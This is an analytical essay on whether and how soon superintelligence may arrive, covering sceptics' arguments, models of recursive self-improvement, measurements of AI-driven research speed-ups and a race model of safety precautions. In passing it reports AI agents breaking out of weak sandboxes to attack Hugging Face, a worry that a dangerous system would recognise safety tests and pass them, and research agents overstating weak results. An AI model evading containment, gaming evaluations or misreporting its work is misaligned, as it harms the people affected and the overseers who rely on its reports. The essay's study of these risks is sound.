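Bostrom advises developers to move quickly until they have a system capable of general AI, then be ready to pause before releasing it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to speed up once they have such a system, because researchers can examine it directly and get its help. In his model, safety progress is very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower after that. The best pause is often between a few months and a few years. In some cases, the best strategy in the model also includes speeding up the earlier work to reach this stage sooner.

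This advice depends on developers being able to learn a lot from the finished system. In one version of the model, a system with a 30% chance of causing disaster fails each safety test 30% of the time. MIRI's researchers would expect a dangerous superintelligence to recognise the test and pass. If they are right, a pause at the end would add much less safety than Bostrom assumes, and hurrying to reach it would be a mistake.

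Bostrom also warns that a pause can do harm. If it comes too early, people may refuse to pause again when it would help more. Work could move to less careful developers or into military projects exempt from the rules. Chips and training methods could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent, which in his view would mean losing the benefits of superintelligence.

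He is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because it ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at only a few months, much shorter than many of the waits his model recommends. If the United States and China were level, he thinks they might agree to temporarily suspend large training runs while inspectors checked that the biggest data centres were idle.

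At this stage the two arguments for speed conflict with each other. A government that expects the runner-up to lose its independence has a strong reason to use its system as soon as it works. Bostrom's argument doesn't favor any country, but it requires whichever finishes first to have time to stop.

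## The case that superintelligence is distant or the wrong thing to plan for

People who want to prepare for superintelligence, ban it, pace it or hurry towards it all assume that somebody may build it and that it would change the world. Some sceptics say nobody can build it, some say nobody will build it soon, and some say it would matter less than people suppose. A person can hold any of these claims without the others. An engineer might think superintelligence is possible but a century away, while an economist might expect it within ten years but doubt that it could do much without human permission.

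### Whether anyone could build it

Searle argued that a program following rules for handling symbols does not understand what the symbols mean. Even if he was right, a program that understood nothing could still design better drugs than any chemist, or break into a power company's network. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sets such objections aside because they give engineers nothing to test.

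Goldfeder and colleagues object to the word "general". Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player in history, but who loses easily to an ordinary computer program. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and seem general to themselves only because they can't see what they are missing. They think no machine could be fully general either. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no learning method works best on every possible problem, because a method does well by making assumptions that suit some problems and not others. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk reply that a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have too little of all three.

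The theorem doesn't rule out superintelligence, which only has to beat people at the kinds of intellectual work that people do. Goldfeder and colleagues even propose that AI research aim for something similar, systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important. One of those colleagues, Yann LeCun, shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain.

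### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun's doubts concern the method most companies use. He left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion to try a different one. In April 2026 he said it was "complete BS" that language models would reach human-level intelligence, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). By June he was a little milder, saying that better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

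He sees three limits:

- Language models learn by predicting, which works for text because the number of possible next tokens is limited. A video has far too many possible next frames. Even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number with more than 3,000 digits.
- A pure language model produces one token after another without searching for the best answer. Some newer systems write many answers and pick the one that scores highest, which LeCun calls a very primitive form of search.
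- Experts can correct a model's answers to common questions, but there are endless uncommon ones. A model that seemed brilliant may then fail at an unfamiliar version of an easy question.

LeCun wants to build a world model, a system that predicts what will happen next, given the present state of the world and a possible action. A robot with a good world model could predict the results of several ways of carrying a full glass across a room and choose one that doesn't spill. In LeCun's design, called JEPA, one part of the system makes an abstract summary of what a camera records, leaving out details it can't predict, and another part predicts the next summary. A good summary can make a hard problem easy, as astronomers found when they began describing the planets as orbiting the Sun. But in training, the system can learn to give everything the same summary, which makes its predictions always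 correct but useless.

He told his audience at Brown that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. His reason was that AI had proved harder than expected for 70 years. That history is a fair reason to be cautious about forecasts, but it can't show how much work remains.

GPT-6 Astra has made LeCun's case against current systems harder to defend. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model worked out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle environments and wrote them down as compact world models. These puzzles are far more orderly than the physical world, so LeCun may still be right about the latter. But a system could use programming or persuasion to do dangerous things without being able to handle physical objects. Developers also don't have to stay with pure language models. LeCun thinks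 the problem is too hard for a small team to solve in secret, so if his approach works, many developers may learn how to copy it.

LeCun is not worried about the result. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the year's incidents with AI agents, including the attack on Hugging Face, were "totally preventable". He said the agents did what people had asked, but their sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain them) were badly designed. Yet an agent can do what people ask and still be dangerous, as Bostrom's hypothetical paperclip machine does. LeCun also said that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, which is a reason to expect more such accidents, even if they are preventable.

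### Marcus after GPT-6 Astra

For nearly a decade the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued that AI needs world models made of explicit symbols and rules. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and felt vindicated that it built such world models. He did not accept its results as proof of general AI. He wrote that the robustness of the new ability mattered most, and he expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. He called his judgment very tentative.

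Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced that AGI had arrived. Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports. Earlier in the year, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had argued in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high scores on set tasks do not show that a system can cope reliably with new ones.

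In December 2024 Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. *On Progress Toward AGI*, by gleem, lists the ten tasks they chose, which include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and making a Nobel-calibre discovery with little or no human help. When Astra came out, Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of the ten. Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. The objection is fair if the list is a test for general AI, since most skilled scientists never make a Nobel-calibre discovery.

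Despite his doubts about AGI, Marcus worries about safety. At an event in December 2025, he called language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI and said "you can't really align them", according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). In September, he noted that Astra seemed easier to align than earlier models but harder to monitor, and doubted that the world was ready for the risks.

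### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI may advance quickly without changing society quickly. They made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The paper describes what they consider the median outcome. As Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, the car and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

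Narayanan and Kapoor divide intelligence into capability (what a system can do) and power (how much it can change the world). In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they predict that people and organisations will mostly keep control, and controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. For example, a very capable system might find a promising drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still have to run the trials and regulators would still have to approve the drug.

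Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to social change into four stages. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate them with software. Language models are a new capability, and a code editor that uses them is a product. In early adoption, individuals make simple apps with the editor, and wider adaptation might bring software personalised for each user. Every stage can be slow. In their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor write that hardly anyone was using OpenAI's "thinking" models almost a year after their release. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, although everyone can see that the delay does harm.

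Their view therefore does not depend on AI progress stalling. They say neither the disappointment with GPT-5 in 2025 nor a breakthrough tomorrow should change anyone's confidence in it. They also don't expect recursive self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because a system can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. They consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

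Narayanan and Kapoor make some testable predictions. They say AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander objects that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is little reason to think humans are near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability depends more on tools than on biology, and that people will have AI tools too.

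Slow adoption is a good reason to expect slow changes in jobs and public services, because customers must first decide to use AI. It is a weaker reason to feel safe, because AI agents can attack an organization whether or not it has adopted them, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. A company can also adopt AI quickly for its own research, and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology.

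Narayanan and Kapoor's case for safety therefore depends more on their claim that people can control advanced AI without aligning it. They think such control needs no scientific breakthrough and "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Many people who work on alignment would strongly disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that, if wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

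### Resilience instead of a single barrier

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* contrasts this with nonproliferation, which relies on a single chokepoint to stop dangerous AI from spreading. If a government restricts a model that is good at hacking, the protection disappears once somebody leaks a copy. Offline backups and up-to-date software help protect a hospital whichever model the attacker uses.

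Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises four kinds of resilience in the original essay. Governments can protect democratic institutions, build the technical and legal capacity for defence, take steps that would help however AI develops, and add measures that assume people remain in control. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make matters much worse. Such measures would presumably include a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted.

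They acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, partly because restricting a few AI companies is easier than improving ordinary policymaking. If this continues, they expect governments to be forced into harsher and less effective measures. A more basic problem is that resilience helps only with disasters that people survive, and if MIRI is right about superintelligence, nobody would survive.

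### Whether alignment research is premature

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He said it might be a problem one day, but nobody could do useful work on it yet because nobody had set foot on the planet. Narayanan and Kapoor argue similarly that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would look like, but that trying to predict computers would have been futile.

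Engineers often learn safety from working machines. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly pressurized it until the metal cracked from fatigue, which showed designers what to guard against. MIRI's researchers doubt that anyone could learn this way from a superintelligence. Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars does not address that doubt, because overpopulation would build up visibly over many years.

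Researchers now have capable systems to study, so Ng's reasoning no longer counts against all alignment work. But if LeCun is right that language models are a dead end, today's experiments may turn out to be useless. The machine he proposes would receive a target state and search for actions that reach it. Soares and Fallenstein worried about that kind of system, so their early work could become more relevant if he succeeds.

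The three sceptical claims have different consequences for early research. If nobody can ever build superintelligence, work on aligning it is wasted, except for whatever also helps with weaker systems. If superintelligence is distant, the research is less urgent, but Ord's reasons for recruiting and training people early still apply. If superintelligence would have little power and be easy to control, alignment research would lose its main purpose even if superintelligence arrived next year.

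### What a small chance can justify

Few sceptics can be certain they are right, and a small chance of a very large disaster may justify some alignment research. Suppose a research programme costs $1 billion, and superintelligence, if somebody builds it, has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people. The table shows what the programme would achieve on different assumptions, using inputs that are all invented.

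| Chance that somebody builds superintelligence | Share of the risk that research removes | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 400,000 | $2,500 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 8,000 | $125,000 |
| 5% | 0.001% | 400 | $2.5 million |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 8 | $125 million |

American regulators often accept safety rules that cost around $10 million for each death prevented. By that standard, someone who sees only a 0.1% chance of superintelligence should still fund the programme if it removes 1% of the risk. If the research is premature and removes only 0.001%, the same person should not fund it. Doubts that early research works can therefore matter as much as doubts that superintelligence is coming.

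Nobody has measured how much alignment research reduces the risk, and it could increase the risk if it helps developers build dangerous systems sooner. Governments might also save more lives by spending the money on vaccines or cyber defence. A large enough disaster can make almost any tiny probability look important, so anyone who relies on such a calculation needs evidence that the probability is more than a guess. The case for a ban would need a separate calculation, because a ban would cost far more than $1 billion and would delay any benefits of superintelligence.

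## Whether superintelligence can be built, and by how many developers

Human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible. A brain is about 1.4 kilograms of ordinary matter, uses roughly as much power as a dim light bulb, and evolved by natural selection. Unless something about living tissue is essential, people could in principle build a machine that does the same work. The example doesn't show how long that would take or which method would succeed, and many sceptics, including LeCun, have doubts about both.

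A machine that only equalled a good researcher would still have advantages over one. It could work faster, remember far more of what it had read, and be copied easily. A person takes about 25 years to become a researcher, and the next person has to start from the beginning, whereas a company can train one model and run as many copies as its chips allow. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, a single frontier developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top human researchers.

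A million competent researchers are not yet a superintelligence, just as a dog's mind run at high speed, in Vinge's example, would not reach human insight. But they might design a better mind, which might then design a better one still. I. J. Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Whether he was right depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

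### When self-improvement speeds up

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study this with models that economists use for technological growth. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, so that when *A* doubles, a developer needs half as much compute to train an equally capable model. Let *L* be the amount of research labour. A simple version of their starting model is

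yearly improvement in *A* = *k* × *L* × *A*^(1 − 1/*r*)

where *k* is a constant and *r* is the return to research. If research effort doubles every year, efficiency settles into doubling *r* times a year.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *k* × *L* × *A*^(−1/*r*). With a fixed human staff, the growth rate falls as *A* rises, because researchers find the easy improvements first. This has happened in farming and chip-making, where steady progress has needed more and more researchers.

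Now suppose AI does all the research. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(1 − 1/*r*), which falls over time if *r* is below 1, stays constant if *r* is 1, and rises if *r* is above 1. The table shows the results if the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| Return to research (*r*) | Fifth doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
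|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years | 512 years | about 1,000 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 7.6 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.9 | 3.2 months | 19 days | 3.4 years |

Good's conclusion therefore requires both a machine that can do research and an *r* that stays above 1. Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and got central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that at such values, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if nothing else slowed it. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This is faster than in the table, which starts from one doubling a year, whereas published estimates of recent efficiency gains range from about threefold to tenfold a year. Chan and colleagues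 call the uncertainty about *r* substantial.

A high return may also not last. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts of the work it is good at and the rest then limits progress. Human work can limit progress in the same way. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If AI did 90% of a company's work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, the company would work ten times as fast, and better AI could not make it any faster until AI took over some of that 10%.

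AI researchers would also have to share the chips on which they test their ideas. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Researchers can already learn something about large models from very small ones, but nobody knows how much they will be able to learn this way. Large training runs also take time, sometimes three months or more, although a developer can keep improving a model it has already trained in the meantime.

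Data may matter most for what kind of superintelligence is possible. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In programming and mathematics, a model can instead make its own attempts and learn from the ones that work, since a computer can check them in seconds. In biology, checking an attempt often requires an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely, in the near term, in tasks that are easy to check than in all tasks. The result might be a system that is far better than anyone at programming and mathematics but mediocre at running a hospital. Such a system could be very good at hacking, though it would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

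### What the measurements say about exceeding people

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) estimate that horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months, having previously assumed 5.5. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. According to the post, growth may slow in 2026 or 2027 because developers cannot keep increasing the share of their compute that they devote to reinforcement learning.

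The measure has since reached its limit. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure new models late or skip them, so a gap in its chart is not evidence that progress has stalled.

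Even if the test included longer tasks, it couldn't show AI doing what no person could, because people can do every task in it. A rising horizon shows only that AI can match people on longer jobs. No one knows what horizon would let a company do without human programmers. Partly for that reason, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, began to rely more on other evidence, such as how much AI speeds programmers up and how much revenue it earns.

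Other tests have the same problem with fast models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a test in which models must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Astra's time horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, but the estimate is imprecise because it is close to the longest horizon the test can measure. The same researchers had expected models to reach about 30 minutes at the end of the decade.

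The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score, which avoids the ceiling of any single test. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The index helps compare models and show whether progress is getting faster, but it does not measure how far any model is from the best human physicist.

The clearest case of AI going beyond people is in mathematics. In late November Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter, *AI #196*, that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It was originally 17.4 million lines long, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Lean can catch gaps in the logic, but people still have to confirm that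 the formal statement matches the real hypothesis. If the proof stands, AI has helped do something that no mathematician had managed alone. However, this is evidence from only one field, where a machine can check the answers, and Claude worked with a human partner.

Models perform unevenly at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite developers' own reports that models beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours, but often failed at complex debugging. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

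### How much AI speeds up its own development

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads, meaning that Claude does the work under only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The index measures who does the work, and a company could hand over a quarter of its work without making progress any faster. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up of its research at less than twofold.

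Anthropic was less sure in private. Brinsa writes that in a confidential version of the same document, the company said it had plausibly passed a factor of two overall, though it thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. METR, which saw that version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models from mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

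On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The estimate covers only well-defined tasks, and METR thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

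Several things make the estimate softer than it looks:

- On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.
- The tests favour tasks with clear answers, on which AI may be improving unusually fast. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison.
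- Employees using the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster to the same degree.
- Outsiders can't check the work. METR states at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

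Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's conclusions harder to check. In a reply reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. He also said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

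The pace of AI progress could double without an intelligence explosion having begun, because better tools might double it once and then raise it no further. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the two cases using a number like the reproduction number of a disease. If the number is above 1, each improvement in AI leads to further improvements that add up to more than the first, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anybody notices a change of pace.

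In September, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI makes research productive enough for AI progress to sustain itself. On past trends, a model gains one ECI point when efficiency improves by roughly 15%. They assume that the return to research is about 1, so progress sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. They used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive, and spread that gain over the 16 points added since early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing. This gives 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or a gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They think even this is too high, because people overestimate how much AI helps them.

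The margin is smaller than it seems, however. If the return to research is 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold falls to about 8%, which 9% would exceed. The 9% is also an average over a period in which each new point was probably worth more than the last. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, think the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold.

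OpenAI and Google are doing this too. In July OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", according to *2027* by The Random Archivist.

### Research that nobody can score automatically

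Most of these figures concern work in which a computer can check whether the answer improved. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that a computer can't check this way. They found two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original researchers then graded what the agents wrote as they would a conference submission.

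The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible ideas, close to those of the human researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction. A second run on one paper, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, went similarly.

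The test covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The papers were poor enough that bias seems an unlikely explanation, though Kapoor and his colleague Narayanan, who took part, had already argued that AI will change society slowly. A better objection is that the models tested are now old. Anthropic's unreleased models from the autumn are more capable, and nobody has published a similar test of them.

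One piece of evidence on the other side is that an automated system once wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a major conference. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the paper was one of three attempts, and that peer review is a poor test of quality. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same submissions, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again.

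The growth model's forecast depends on whether people will always have to supply this kind of judgment or whether it is just the last part of the work to be automated. If people will always have to supply it, progress may speed up several times over and then level off. Anthropic has reported tentative evidence that they won't. Its researchers compared Claude's decisions about what to try next with those of people. In April, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from half the time for the company's 2025 models.

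### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, responded to METR's estimate within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone now makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. All of them expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this milestone as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

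Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given the superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029. His forecast was the group's boldest at the time, yet it put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%. Such a surprise could mean that either the model or METR's number is badly wrong, and Lifland and colleagues say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about where the model failed. Their simpler methods, which extend recent trends in a line or curve, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods rely on the same few months of data from the same company.

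The group's record so far is mixed. In 2025 several of its members published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress by early 2026 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. However, the 1.7-fold speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario.

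Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and warns against plans that work only if one arrives that year or only if one doesn't. In May, Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help.

Other forecasters have been much slower to expect an acceleration. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective compute (chips and algorithmic efficiency combined) would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of prediction, gave 8%. Ord's median for transformative AI is still 2038. These forecasts are about different events, and two of them came before METR's report, so they contradict each other less than their dates suggest. Even so, well-informed people disagree by a decade. The evidence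 supports treating 2027 as a serious possibility, but not counting on it. Much of the disagreement comes from how far people trust a short run of fast progress, since a small change in an exponential curve now moves the date by years.

### Who can afford to build it

The most advanced models are becoming more expensive to develop. Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the other 90% into experiments. At that ratio, a company that spends $1 billion on compute for a final run needs about $9 billion more for experiments. Public opposition also limits data-centre construction in the United States, where developers cancelled at least 20 projects in the first three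 months of 2026 after local protests.

These costs keep the number of leading developers low. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists six in the top tier of the Arena leaderboard, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model was rated 1,503, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494, OpenAI's 1,481, Alibaba's 1,449 and DeepSeek's 1,424. The ratings work as in chess, so the 79-point gap between first and sixth means that voters would prefer Anthropic's model to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time. Six developers from two countries can therefore make models that an ordinary user struggles to tell apart. However, votes on everyday answers are a poor guide to who could automate AI research, because that depends more on chips.

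Capability that only the leading developers can afford today gets cheaper every year. The table shows the price of repeating a $1 billion training run at different rates of improvement, assuming the price of computing stays the same.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | $667 million | $444 million | $296 million |
| 3 times | $333 million | $111 million | $37 million |
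| 6 times | $167 million | $28 million | about $5 million |
| 10 times | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million |

A common estimate is that pretraining becomes three times more efficient each year, and a recent estimate for all methods together is tenfold. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found lower gains, of only about 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. If they are right, many of the best new methods help only developers who already have a great deal of compute, and costs fall more slowly for everyone else than the usual estimates imply.

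At $37 million, hundreds of companies and most governments could pay for the run, but they would still be behind the leaders. In the same three years, compute growing fourfold a year would increase 64 times and efficiency 27 times, so the leader's new model would have over 1,700 times as much effective compute as its old one. Whether this gap is reassuring depends on what superintelligence requires. If a fixed amount of compute and know-how is enough, one of a handful of developers will get there first, but dozens could follow within a few years.

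Open-weight models reduce the time other developers need to catch up, because a company can download the result of a training run for free and train it further. The best closed model led the best open-weight one by 3.3% on the Arena leaderboard in March 2026, compared with 0.5% in August 2024, so open-weight models have recently lost a little ground there.

Theft could have a similar effect. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model. A thief who knew the method could skip most of the experiments, which account for nine-tenths of the compute in the OpenAI figures.

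Self-improvement could instead widen the gaps between developers. Suppose one developer is six months ahead. If it works at twice the old pace, it makes a year's worth of progress by the old standard in those six months, and at ten times the pace it makes five years' worth. Its rivals can speed up too, but only with the models they have, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models behind Anthropic's recent gains are unreleased. Even so, each rival that keeps its chips and staff can go through the same stages later. A fast takeoff would make it more likely that one developer reaches superintelligence well before the others, but it wouldn't make it harder for the second to get there unless the first decides to stop it.

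## Whether competition makes developers less careful

If several developers can build superintelligence, each must decide how much time to spend on safety while the others keep working. Vinge and Amodei both thought this would tempt developers to cut corners, but neither worked out how strong the effect might be. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model to find out.

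### A race in which precautions cost time

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

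A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The size of μ determines how far a team can catch up by taking fewer precautions. If μ is 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest by dropping all its precautions while the strongest keeps all of its own. If μ is 8, doing so closes only an eighth of the gap between them.

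Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it, the difference between succeeding itself and watching someone else succeed. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

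*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

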